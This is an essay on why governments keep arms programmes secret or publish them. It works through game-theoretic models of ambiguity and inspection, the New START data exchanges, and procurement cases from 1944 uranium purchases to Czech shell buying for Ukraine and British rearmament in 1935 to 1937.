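China does not publish a count of its nuclear weapons. Its officials say that it keeps only the minimum force it needs, that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals before asking others for openness. Secrecy can also protect a small force, because an enemy that knew the number and location of its weapons might hope to destroy them all in a first strike. American officials reply that the rapid growth of China's arsenal is hard to reconcile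 with a minimum force, and that silence about it encourages others to plan for the worst.

The best-known outside estimates of China's nuclear arsenal come from the Pentagon's yearly reports to Congress. In 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double within a decade. In 2021 it predicted at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. That year private researchers found large fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs, but could not see how many would hold missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that production had slowed. If the later figures are right, the 2020 forecast was too low. American analysts of the missile gap had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, so a rival's silence can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates.

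### Refusing inspection instead of building weapons

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but outsiders assume that it does. Ambiguity can also protect a country that has no advanced weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) recounts that before 2003 Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The paper calls such a policy "deterrence by doubt" and argues that it can reduce the number of countries that arm.

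In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power decides whether to start a weapons programme, and a big power decides whether to attack. The small power can admit inspectors, who are cheap and never make mistakes. The big power may be a dove, which doesn't attack; a hawk, which attacks whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces. The big power can't rule out that the small power is what they call "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists.

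Suppose half of big powers are doves, a quarter are opportunists and a quarter are hawks. A programme lowers the small power's payoff by 8 and succeeds 80% of the time. An attack lowers that payoff by 30 if the small power is unarmed and by 5 if it is armed.

If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power faces a 50% chance of attack, from hawks and opportunists, and an armed one faces a 25% chance, from hawks alone. The expected loss from staying unarmed is 0.5 × 30 = 15. The expected loss from arming is 12, made up of 8 for the programme, 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 = 1 for the case where it succeeds, and 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 for the case where it fails. The small power therefore arms.

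If an ordinary small power refuses inspection, the chance of attack, p, is the same whether or not it has weapons. The programme then saves it 0.8 × 25 × p, or 20p, which covers the cost of 8 only if p is at least 40%. In equilibrium p is 40%. If p were lower, ordinary small powers would stop arming and opportunists would attack more often. If p were higher, ordinary small powers would all arm and some opportunists would hold back.

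How often the small power arms depends on what the big power could gain and lose. In this example, the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, and if the country is armed, that gain is reduced by 40. If the big power leaves an armed country alone, it loses 10, or 60 in the one case in ten where that country is crazy. These values produce the shares of doves, opportunists and hawks given above and the results below.

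| | Inspectors reveal everything | The small power refuses inspection |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary small power starts a programme | 100% | 54% |
| The small power ends up armed | 80% | 47% |
| The big power attacks if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| The big power attacks if it is armed | 25% | 40% |
| The big power attacks, overall | 30% | 40% |

Every type of big power is better off in the right-hand column, because it is less likely to face an armed opponent. It also attacks more often. Some of these attacks are mistakes by opportunists, who would have held back if they had known the small power was armed.

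In this equilibrium, an armed small power does not show its weapons, because the big power would take the display as evidence that the small power was the crazy type and would be more likely to attack. Under the unravelling argument, by contrast, an armed small power would show its weapons to prevent such mistakes.

The benefit of ambiguity depends on the cost of weapons. In the example, if a programme cost more than about 9, an ordinary small power would stay unarmed even under inspection, and the usual case for inspectors would hold. If it cost less than 6, the small power would arm either way, and refusing inspection would only hide the result. At a cost between 6 and 7.5, ambiguity would still discourage some arming, but some opportunists would rather have the information.

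Where big powers disagree in this way, Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can matter even though no message carries a penalty in itself. Opportunists who want the information demand inspections, and the small power arms in response. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message because they want the small power to stay unarmed. Hawks want this because they would rather attack a country without weapons. The arrangement fails if hawks are too common, because the small power then has no reason to trust a friendly message.

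### Arming in secret

In models by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori (2008), two states begin with no private information. Each invests in military strength, and then they bargain and go to war if they fail to agree. Meirowitz and Sartori find that states have an incentive to keep their arms secret, so that each must guess exactly how strong the other is, even though this can lead to war. The states thus create the private information that Fearon's argument starts with.

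The earlier bargaining example shows why a challenger cannot stay certain about whether a defender has secretly armed. The challenger demands 40 of a prize worth 100 if it thinks the defender is strong, and 80 if it thinks the defender is weak. In this version, the defender is weak unless it secretly spends 10 on arms. If the challenger were sure that the defender had armed, the defender could save the 10 and still face only the demand for 40. If the challenger were sure that the defender had not armed, it would demand 80, and the defender would do better to arm and fight.

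In the stable outcome, the defender arms two times in three and the challenger demands 80 one time in four. The challenger then expects 40 from either demand. The defender expects 50 whether it arms (60 − 10) or not (¾ × 60 + ¼ × 20). War follows when the challenger demands 80 from an armed defender, which happens ⅔ × ¼ = ⅙ of the time. If the defender could arm only openly, it would always arm, and there would be no war.

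In both of these examples, secrecy leads to fewer weapons and more wars. Baliga and Sjöström present ambiguity as potentially useful because they compare it with perfect inspection, which would expose a small power's weakness to opportunists and drive it to arm. Meirowitz and Sartori emphasize the danger because their states have no secrets until they arm, so the risk of war comes from guessing about each other's weapons. Neither model has a third country watching. An abstract for *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a harder problem, in which one adversary would attack a country if it were weak and another would attack if it were becoming strong. Ambiguity can then be an equilibrium, depending on how aggressive the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Saddam seems to have been in roughly this position, facing Iran and the United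 States.

These models apply better to Iraq than to France or Britain. A rival unsure whether a country has any nuclear weapons may change its decision when it finds out, but it has less reason to change it after learning whether France has 290 warheads or 350.

### What Russia and the United States told each other

Two rivals can also exchange figures that they don't publish. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each deploy no more than 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads. Twice a year each gave the other detailed data on its missiles, bombers and bases, while the public saw mainly totals. Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end, which were covered to hide their design.

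The treaty left out warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons, and it counted each bomber as a single warhead however many it could carry. Each side still learned from the exchange how many of the counted weapons the other had and how fast that number was changing. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. President Putin said the West was helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such sites. He also complained that the treaty left out the British and French arsenals. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and soon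 stopped sending its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost three years after the exchange ended.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer would have preserved a ceiling without the data or inspections needed to check it.

### When inspectors learn too much

Putin had political reasons to suspend the treaty, but his complaint about bomber bases points to a real difficulty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this difficulty has prevented many agreements that would have benefited both sides. Two rivals could avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing at the start to the outcome it would produce. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they seldom do this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere.

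In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm and the other monitors it. A deal between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the monitor must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. The security requirement is that the monitor must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build arms of its own to exploit what it has learned.

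Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 20 to the inspected state, compared with an arms race. Cheating costs 4, has a 40% chance of success before the next inspection, and gains 50 if it succeeds. The expected gain is 0.4 × 50 − 4 = 16. The cheat loses the 20 if the new weapons appear or if inspectors find the programme first. With S for the value of the deal, λ for the chance of success, G for the gain, k for the cost and t for the chance that inspectors detect an unfinished programme, cheating doesn't pay if

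S[λ + t(1 − λ)] ≥ λG − k.

Here that means 20(0.4 + 0.6t) ≥ 16, so t must be at least two thirds. (This leaves out the model's discounting of future gains, and assumes that detected cheating simply returns both sides to the arms race.)

Suppose the deal is worth at most 54 to the monitoring state. A surprise attack is worth 30 to it without inspections, and each ten-percentage-point increase in t adds 4, because inspectors also learn where the defences are weak. The attack becomes the better choice once t passes 60%. The monitor needs at least 67% and the inspected state can't safely allow more than 60%, so no level of inspection works for both. If each ten points added only 3, the limit would rise to 80%, and any level between 67% and 80% would support a deal.

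The deal fails because the monitor can't commit to ignoring what it learns. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the inspected state could admit as many inspectors as the monitor wanted, and an agreement would always be possible. In the earlier account of preventive war, a powerful state attacks because it can't see whether a weaker one is arming. Coe and Vaynman add a reason why the weaker state may be afraid to allow inspections. Their online appendix formally extends the main results to a case in which both sides can arm.

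Some capabilities are easy to monitor from outside. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited them without inspections. The British scare of 1909 is consistent with this, because the Admiralty was wrong mainly about how soon German ships would be ready, whereas a treaty needs to establish whether a forbidden ship exists. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, since reservists and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and inspectors of AI development would face the same difficulty.

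Coe and Vaynman also offer fear of a coup, rather than deterrence by doubt, as an explanation for Saddam's obstruction of inspectors. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, whose job was both to hide the weapons programmes and to guard Saddam. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. That pattern fits a fear of coups better than a general wish to keep enemies uncertain, though Saddam could have had both motives.

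The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles show how changing inspection methods can help. These missiles were on mobile launchers and could escape detection by satellites, so verifying a ban required inspectors. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth, radar and industrial processes.

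In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the risk of detection high enough. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

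Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to a milder trade-off. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted to reduce military spending. A government that wants an agreement may judge the risks of inspection more leniently. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, including changes of leadership, can itself make arms control possible. The sensor made inspection safer, but we can't tell from the history whether Gorbachev's predecessors would have accepted it.

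## How news of a build-up raises its cost

Cost inflation gives a government a reason to keep a build-up secret even if no rival is watching. Costs can rise in four ways, and secrecy works better against some than others.

News of a build-up can show a supplier how much the buyer will pay. Suppose a factory can make an engine for 60 and the air ministry would pay up to 100. A supplier who doesn't know the ministry's limit may ask for 75, for fear of losing the order. If a minister then promises that 500 new aircraft will be flying by March, the supplier can ask for much more. According to the National Park Service (2025), Edgar Sengier, who ran the Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo, similarly learned the value of his uranium from British and French offers. In 1940 he shipped about 1,200 tons of ore to the United States, partly because he might find a higher bidder there.

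Traders and rival buyers who learn of a build-up can buy scarce inputs first. A trader who expects a ministry to need nickel next year can buy it now and sell it to the ministry later. A rival government may want the nickel for itself. AI companies face the same problem with memory chips and land for data centres.

Suppliers with little spare capacity raise prices for all their customers when demand grows. They don't need to know who is buying or why, so prices rise even if the build-up is secret.

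Lenders who expect a government to borrow more may demand higher interest, a problem Britain faced with its defence loan of 1937. On 4 March 2025 the parties forming Germany's next government agreed to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the constitutional limit on borrowing, and to create a €500 billion infrastructure fund. The next day the interest rate on ten-year German government bonds rose by about 0.3 percentage points, the largest daily rise since 1990. That adds €300 million a year to the interest on each €100 billion borrowed. The infrastructure fund and hopes of faster growth probably explain part of the rise. Germany couldn't have kept the plan secret, because parliament had to amend the constitution.

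### What purchases do to the price, and what announcements add

The effect of extra demand on a price depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which output grows when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases. If a programme adds d% to demand and the price rises by p%, output grows by sp and total purchases grow by d − ep. The market balances when these are equal, which gives

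p = d / (s + e).

If a programme adds 10% to demand, and the elasticities of supply and demand are 0.2 and 0.3, the price rises by about 10 / 0.5 = 20%. Output grows by 4%, and the remaining 6% comes from other customers buying less. If there were enough spare capacity to make the supply elasticity 2, the price would rise by only about 4%.

A government that already buys in the market pays the higher price on every unit it buys. If it used to buy 30 units at a price of 1 and now buys 40 at 1.2, its bill rises from 30 to 48, so the ten extra units in effect cost 18.

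The ministry's purchases cause this rise whether or not anyone announces them. Secrecy can only prevent an earlier rise, which happens when traders and suppliers react to the news before the ministry buys. Suppose the price starts at 100, and the ministry adds 2.5% to demand in the first year and 10% in the second. If the programme is secret, the price is 105 in the first year and 120 in the second, so the ministry pays 2.5 × 105 + 10 × 120 = 1,462.5.

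If the ministry announces the programme, traders expect a price of 120 next year. With interest and storage at 7% a year, they will pay up to 120 / 1.07, or about 112, now. The ministry's bill rises to 2.5 × 112 + 10 × 120 = 1,480, so secrecy saves 17.5, or 1.2%. The actual saving is probably even smaller, because the traders will sell their stocks in the second year and bring the price down.

### Uranium, 1944

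The United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust in 1944 to buy uranium and thorium around the world, and kept its work top secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) lists its aims as supplying the American atomic bomb programme and keeping uranium from other countries, especially the Soviet Union, and does not mention price as a motive. To avoid congressional oversight, the programme moved tens of millions of dollars through the personal bank account of its director, General Leslie Groves.

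*The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944), sent to London in September 1944, sets out Belgium's uranium agreement with the United States and Britain. Its stated purpose was to control uranium "for the protection of civilization". Belgium promised ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and gave the other two governments first refusal on all Congolese uranium until ten years after the contract ended. In return, they agreed to help the mining company get the materials it needed to reopen the mine. The three governments were to treat the agreement as a military secret, and a separate contract would set the price.

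The sums involved also suggest that price was a minor concern. In May 1943 the United States bought a smaller lot of rich Congolese ore at $1.045 per pound, according to the US Department of Energy. At that rate, the 3.44 million pounds of 1944 ore would have cost about $3.6 million, out of about $2 billion for the whole bomb programme. If publicity had doubled the price, the extra cost would have been less than 0.2% of the total. The 1944 ore may have cost more, especially since the mine had to reopen, but even at several times the price it would have been a small part of the total.

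Sengier knew the value of uranium before the Americans started buying, so secrecy couldn't hide it from him, though it may have kept other bidders away. Joint buying probably did more to hold down the price, since it stopped Britain and the United States from bidding against each other. By December 1945, the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the uranium output of producing countries, according to *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945). This slowed the Soviet Union, but a spy in the British Embassy in Washington passed it some of the Trust's secrets, its geologists found new deposits, and it tested its first bomb in 1949.

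### Shells for Ukraine, 2024

The Czech government began finding artillery shells for Ukraine outside the European Union in February 2022 and kept the scheme secret for two years. The Netherlands and Denmark joined it privately. In February 2024, when Ukraine was desperately short of shells, President Petr Pavel announced that the Czechs had located 800,000 and needed money to buy them. Tomáš Kopečný, a Czech envoy who helped run the scheme, said in European Pravda's *We can find 1.5–2 million shells for Ukraine within a year* (2024) that publicity had helped because many more countries came forward. He added that the Czechs still withheld the sums involved and the shells' countries of origin.

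The organisers of the Czech initiative to buy ammunition for Ukraine had reasons other than price for withholding the sellers' names. IJ4EU, a fund for investigative journalism, reports that the sellers were mainly in neutral and pro-Russian countries, which insisted on anonymity. The Czech defence minister also feared that Russia would try to disrupt the deals, according to Ukrinform's *First batch of ammo purchased under Czech initiative arrives in Ukraine*.

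By the end of May 2024, Kopečný said that the 800,000 shells would cost more than twice the original €1.5 billion. He explained that the market reacts when many buyers appear at once, and that Ukraine's allies compete with each other unless they coordinate. Nikolaienko (2024), in *Czech scandal*, reports that unnamed people in the arms trade blamed the scheme for a 20% rise in prices.

The prices in the table come from Kopečný's interview, commercial offers obtained by RFE/RL and its partners, and two reports of German contributions. The reports are Interfax-Ukraine's *Czech Republic to allocate tens of millions of euros for initiative* and Daily News' *Німеччина виділить ще 300 млн євро на закупівлю боєприпасів для України* (2026).

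| Date | Price per shell | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about €1,900 | Original estimate for 800,000 shells of two calibres |
| About February 2024 | €2,500 | A Turkish maker's offer of 155 mm shells to a Czech dealer |
| February 2024 | €3,200 | The dealer's offer of seemingly similar shells to the Czech government |
| 2024 | €3,200 | Germany: €576 million for 180,000 rounds |
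| May 2024 | over €3,750 | Revised estimate for the same 800,000 shells |
| June 2026 | €6,000 | Germany: €300 million for 50,000 shells |

The announcement may have raised prices between the two estimates for the 800,000 shells, since only five countries had paid by the end of May, or the original estimate may have been too low. Postimees' *Estonia knows where to purchase two billion euros' worth of shells* put the world price at around €2,500 that spring. Germany's average of €3,200 was no higher than the dealer's offer in February, which is evidence against a large later rise in the price of 155 mm shells. Kopečný said that world prices had already quadrupled since before the war and that the rise had slowed.

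Competition from Russia is easier to see with 122 mm shells, which Russia also uses, than with 155 mm shells, which only Western guns fire. The Czechs had planned to buy 300,000 of the 122 mm shells and 500,000 of the 155 mm. Kopečný said that the shells often went to whichever side made an advance payment first. Online.ua's *In the Czech Republic, they claim that there is a lack of* reported that Ukraine would get only the 155 mm shells that year, and that Russia had begun to press suppliers after the Czech scheme started. However, Russia would have wanted 122 mm shells without any Czech announcement.

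Publicity may have been worthwhile even if it raised the price of shells by 20%, as claimed. The scheme had raised about €1.6 billion by mid-2024, enough for 500,000 shells at €3,200 each. Without the 20% rise, each shell would have cost about €2,667 and the same money would have bought 600,000. Publicity therefore increased the number of shells the scheme could buy if it would have raised less than €1.33 billion in private. It probably would have, because without Germany's €576 million the total would have been only about €1 billion. However, Germany might have joined a private scheme too, and the calculation leaves out the higher prices that Ukraine and its allies paid on other purchases.

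The Czechs delivered 1.3 million large-calibre shells during the two years of secrecy, then 1.5 million in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025, according to Czech Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Half of countries withdraw from Czech ammunition initiative for Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian officials have given RFE/RL a more modest account, without a number. The shortage of early 2024 would also have made donors more willing to give in any case.

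### Why published orders can lower the price

A supplier adds capacity only if it expects to sell the extra output. Pavel Beran, a director at the Czech ammunition maker STV Group, said that most of its orders were for the next few months, with no guarantee of demand in later years (Šotová, Barca and Flis, 2024, *Why the EU Fails to Deliver on Arms Pledges to Ukraine*). ZVS, a Slovak producer, was investing more than €100 million to increase its output from at most 20,000 shells a year to over 120,000. Before interest, a company that spends €100 million to make 100,000 more shells a year must recover €500 on each extra shell if it expects two years of orders, but only €100 if it expects ten.

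If an announcement in the two-year example leads suppliers to expand, raising the elasticity of supply from 0.2 to 0.7 by the second year, the price that year rises by 10% instead of 20%. Traders would then pay no more than about 103 in the first year, so they don't push the price above 105. The ministry's bill is 2.5 × 105 + 10 × 110 = 1,362.5. Secrecy would have saved the ministry 17.5 if capacity were fixed, but it costs the ministry 100 if an announcement would have led suppliers to expand.

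A ministry can also give suppliers a long contract in secret, as the Combined Development Trust did with the Congo mine. But then only the companies the ministry chooses to tell know about it. Shell makers depend on gunpowder, and Explosia, the Czech state company that makes it, did not expect to double production before 2026. A powder maker that hears of a shell programme only when orders arrive will start expanding late. In the Second World War the American government openly sought vanadium, a metal used in armaments. According to the Utah Geological Survey, a federal company set out to acquire five million pounds of it and raised the base price it paid for ore.

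European governments have recently given suppliers more notice. Rheinmetall opened a shell factory in northern Germany in August 2025, about 18 months after breaking ground, and plans to make up to 350,000 shells a year there by 2027. While the factory was being built, Germany signed an ammunition contract with the company worth up to €8.5 billion. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Záměr pořizování vojenské munice Ministerstvem obrany ČR* (2025) sets out future ammunition purchases to encourage Czech companies to invest in production. The ministry also plans to use exemptions from public tendering, so companies can see the demand but may not be able to compete for all of it.

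There is little sign yet that publishing demand has made shells cheaper. Germany's June 2026 contribution works out at almost twice the price per shell of its 2024 purchase. The two may not be comparable, since Nikolaienko reports that half of the ammunition in the earlier purchase was old. Brussels Signal's *EU ammo supplier accused of profiteering with Soviet era stockpiles* (2026) says that stocks of old shells fit for refurbishment are now running low. Poland announced a large ammunition programme in March 2023, and that December it ordered nearly 300,000 shells from a state-led consortium for almost 11 billion zloty. That is roughly €8,500 per shell, though the order may include more than the bare shells.

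Secret contracts can also raise prices by limiting competition and scrutiny. The Czech scheme used five Czech companies as intermediaries. The government held no public tenders and did not disclose how it chose them. One official said that five companies were easier to watch than 20 and that a larger group increased the risk of leaks to Russia. RFE/RL's sources put the companies' commissions at up to 13%, compared with no more than 3% for Ukrainian state brokers. A former head of Ukraine's procurement agency said that brokers in the scheme often paid 10–20% more for shells than her agency could negotiate, though she also said they handled paperwork quickly and managed difficult deliveries.

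Lukáš Wagenknecht, a Czech senator, estimated that buying without tenders had raised the price of one German-funded supply by 22.4%. Arms traders blamed the scheme for a similar rise of 20%, but they said its demand had pushed up the market, whereas Wagenknecht said a lack of open competition had let dealers overcharge. These explanations support opposite policies. The senator's evidence included the offers at €2,500 and €3,200. The gap is 22% of the higher price, but it shows an excessive margin only if the shells and terms were the same. The dealer's parent company, CSG, denied profiteering.

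Wagenknecht preferred the British-run fund for Ukraine, which advertises to suppliers and later publishes how much it has bought. According to the Czech Ministry of Defence, a Czech Senate committee decided in September 2024 that publishing every detail would endanger security and foreign policy, and that the process was open to donors. Donors could choose among offers and audit them, and when the head of the Czech agency spoke to the Kyiv Post (2025), their contributions for 2025 were already 29% above the 2024 total. But donors who see offers from only five chosen companies can't know what other companies would have charged.

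Secrecy can hide a cost overrun from the people who might stop it. In 1988 two American companies signed a contract to develop the A-12, a secret stealth attack aircraft for the US Navy, at a maximum price of about $4.8 billion. Few people outside the programme had access to its cost reports. In April 1990 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, told Congress that the programme was on course. In June the companies told the Navy that they would exceed the maximum price by more than they could absorb. A Navy inquiry found that managers had discounted warnings from cost analysts. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991, saying that no one could tell him how much more it would cost. Secrecy was at most part of the cause, because the A-12 was also overweight and hard to build, and open programmes overrun too.

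Publishing suppliers' prices can raise costs, because suppliers can use the information to avoid undercutting each other. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing what individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk and two other economists found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. A ministry helps suppliers plan when it publishes how many shells it will need, but publishing each supplier's price may help them keep prices high.

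### When secrecy saves money

Secrecy saves the most when a buyer can get everything it needs from existing owners before the news gets out. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company used front companies to buy about 27,000 acres in Florida, at an average of around $200 an acre. Land prices nearby soared after the public learned who the buyer was in 1965. Publicity could not have increased the supply, because no one can manufacture land. A government buying an existing stock of ore or old shells is in a similar position if its order is small or quick enough that sellers don't notice the extra demand.

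To buy in secret, a buyer also needs to have the money already. The Czechs could buy in secret while a few governments were paying, but they had to go public to find more donors. Losing donors can also raise prices. The number of countries paying into the Czech scheme fell from 18 to nine after Andrej Babiš became prime minister in December 2025. CSG's owner says in Banker's *9 държави са се оттеглили от коалицията за боеприпаси за Украйна* (2026) that some donors now buy directly from his company or other suppliers, which could lead them to bid against each other. The EU has tried to encourage joint buying through SAFE, a fund of up to €150 billion in defence loans adopted in 2025.

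If suppliers must build factories, the government should usually tell them how much it will buy and for how many years. It can still withhold its deadline, the most it would pay and the names of sellers it has approached. It also needs several suppliers to compete for the order, and an auditor who can see what they charge. In the two-year example with fixed capacity, secrecy saves 1.2%, so the government would lose money overall if a supplier overcharged by 2% because no one else could bid.

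## Britain from 1935 to 1939: one government, several answers

Between 1935 and 1939 the British government changed its mind about which rearmament figures to publish. Ministers gave the first-line strength of the air force in 1935 but withheld it in 1938. In 1936 they said it was too early to give a total cost, then published a rough one in 1937. Parliamentary debates and newspapers record the reasons they gave in public, but their private reasons are harder to recover. Gibbs warns in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of rearmament policy, that Cabinet records do not normally show what went on inside the departments, so historians often have to infer motives from what ministers did.

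### The White Paper of March 1935

On 4 March 1935 the government issued a White Paper, an official statement of policy for Parliament, to explain why it wanted more money for defence. Miller's *The White Papers, 1935–1936* calls this a watershed because it finally made rearmament and the gaps in Britain's defences public. Officials had known about many of the gaps for years. Miller attributes the silence to voters' dislike of military spending. At a by-election in Fulham in 1933, for example, a government majority of more than 14,500 turned into a Labour majority of nearly 5,000. If he is right, ministers had been hiding the gaps mainly from their own public.

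In the White Paper, the government drew particular attention to German rearmament, days before the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, was due in Berlin for talks. The Germans postponed his visit, and Hitler stayed indoors with a cold. *Der Angriff*, a Nazi newspaper, called the document an attempt to intimidate Germany on the eve of negotiations, according to Papers Past's *Storm of Protest*. Hitler's disarmament envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, was milder, saying in an interview reprinted in Papers Past's *Germany's Feelings* that Germans were disappointed rather than indignant, and that none of them could understand the timing. The *Daily Telegraph* replied, in a report in Papers Past, that the talks would have been unreal if Britain had kept its position quiet, and that the British public also needed to know it.

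On 16 March, twelve days after the White Paper, Germany announced conscription and a peacetime army of 36 divisions (Hansard, 1935). Planning for an army of that size must have begun before the White Paper appeared. Hitler had also re-established the German air force on 26 February, before the White Paper came out, and according to an account on Weapons and Warfare, the paper gave him the cue he wanted to announce it. He probably used the White Paper as a pretext. The harm to Britain that can be traced to publication is a few weeks' delay in the talks.

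### Hitler's claim of parity

When Simon visited Berlin at the end of March, Hitler told him that Germany had already reached air parity with Britain. Simon confirmed to the Commons on 3 April that Hitler had said this, adding that Hitler had spoken "in general terms" (Hansard (1935)).

The claim was hard to refute because people counted air forces in different ways. In February a newspaper had used a French estimate that gave Germany 1,100 aircraft, trainers included, against 1,400 for Britain (Papers Past's *Air Locarno*). One account on Weapons and Warfare gives Germany 1,888 aircraft of all types that month. Another on the same site gives it about 500 in March, of which only 200 were operational first-line machines. Neither account can settle the total, but the figure of 200 should be compared with British strength because Britain also counted first-line aircraft. Britain had 580 at home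 that May, so on this measure Hitler was claiming nearly three times what he had.

British ministers had made themselves vulnerable to such a claim. In March 1934 Stanley Baldwin, deputy to Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald, had promised that Britain would not be weaker in the air than any country within striking distance. Winston Churchill quoted the pledge to the Commons in a speech reproduced by the International Churchill Society (1935), and MacDonald repeated it the same day. British plans now depended on how strong ministers believed Germany was in the air, so an overestimate would lead Britain to build more.

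Earl Winterton, a Conservative member of Parliament, pressed the government for figures on air strength that spring. Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister, told him that the Royal Air Force still had a margin of superiority "if all relevant factors are taken into account". Sassoon refused to give monthly aircraft production, saying that no Continental country published its own, but repeated that Britain would order over 1,000 aircraft in the current financial year (Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany Air Strength*). In May MacDonald refused Winterton's request to publish a table of British and German first-line aircraft, but promised as full a statement as possible in the coming debate (Hansard (1935)).

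In private, the Cabinet largely accepted Hitler's claim, and the committee it set up concluded that the position was worse than anyone had supposed, according to Weapons and Warfare. According to the RAF's official history, on ibiblio, ministers now wanted to expand faster than the Air Staff, who feared that very rapid growth would ruin the quality of the force. On 22 May the government announced a target of about 1,500 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937, up from 580 (Time's *Great Britain* (1935)). Baldwin admitted to the Commons that he had been wrong the previous November about how fast Germany would build.

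Hitler's exaggeration therefore probably led Britain to order more aircraft than it otherwise would have, though Germany's real growth would have justified some increase. It may also have made Britain more cautious in dealing with him, a benefit Khrushchev did not get from his missile bluff. British fear of German bombing grew after the Berlin meeting. In October 1936 British military planners said they were convinced that Germany would open a war by attempting a "knock-out" blow from the air (Weapons and Warfare), and many historians count that fear among the reasons for Britain's caution over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

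British ministers were still disclosing the size of their air force at the end of 1935. In December Sassoon put first-line strength at about 1,180 aircraft, up from 1,015 in May (Hansard (1935)), or growth of about 24 a month. Meeting the target announced in May required about 42 a month for the home force alone. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the December count seems to cover the whole air force and some of its squadrons were still forming. A German officer could still have concluded that the expansion was starting slowly. In July 1939 Sir Kingsley Wood refused to make this kind of calculation possible.

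### March 1936: a programme without a total

The next White Paper, in March 1936, set out plans for ships, battalions and aircraft, but the government called any estimate of the total cost premature, according to Time. Newspapers complained most about the missing estimate. Papers Past's *The White Paper* reports satisfaction in the Commons that the navy would have 70 cruisers, and regret at how few details were given.

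Baldwin, by now Prime Minister, defended the omission (Hansard). The government wanted to be free to cut the programme if disarmament talks succeeded and to enlarge it if things got worse. Aircraft were changing so quickly that a fixed plan would soon be out of date. The government had also decided to start two battleships early in 1937 but not how many would follow, and battleships could become one of the largest items in the programme.

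These uncertainties were real, but the government had a private estimate. In November 1935 the committee of officials behind the programme had put its cost at a little over £400 million on top of normal spending over five years. Baldwin was right that nobody could know the final cost, but he could have given the estimate with a warning, or given a range. Outsiders were not far off. The most conservative guesses in circulation that month were at least £300 million, according to The Spectator's *Financing Rearmament* (1936).

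Baldwin's speech contains an argument against his own reticence. He said that an aggressor would start a war unless it knew in advance that it would meet powerful opposition at once. He also complained that democracies were "handicapped" by having to deal with defence in public, while other countries could spend large sums outside their published budgets. By his own account of deterrence, publicity could help Britain, because foreign governments had more reason to believe in spending that Parliament had openly approved.

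Suppliers also knew about the build-up, even though the government withheld the total. The report in Papers Past describes firms already competing for specialised workers, and engineers and shipbuilders could learn much about the coming work from the list of planned ships.

### February 1937: first a loan, then a total

On 11 February 1937 Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that defence spending was growing too fast to be met from taxes. He asked for power to borrow up to £400 million over five years (Hansard (1937)). He said that nobody could yet predict the total he would have to raise, but that parliamentary custom required the bill to state a limit, so he had to give a figure before he was ready to explain it.

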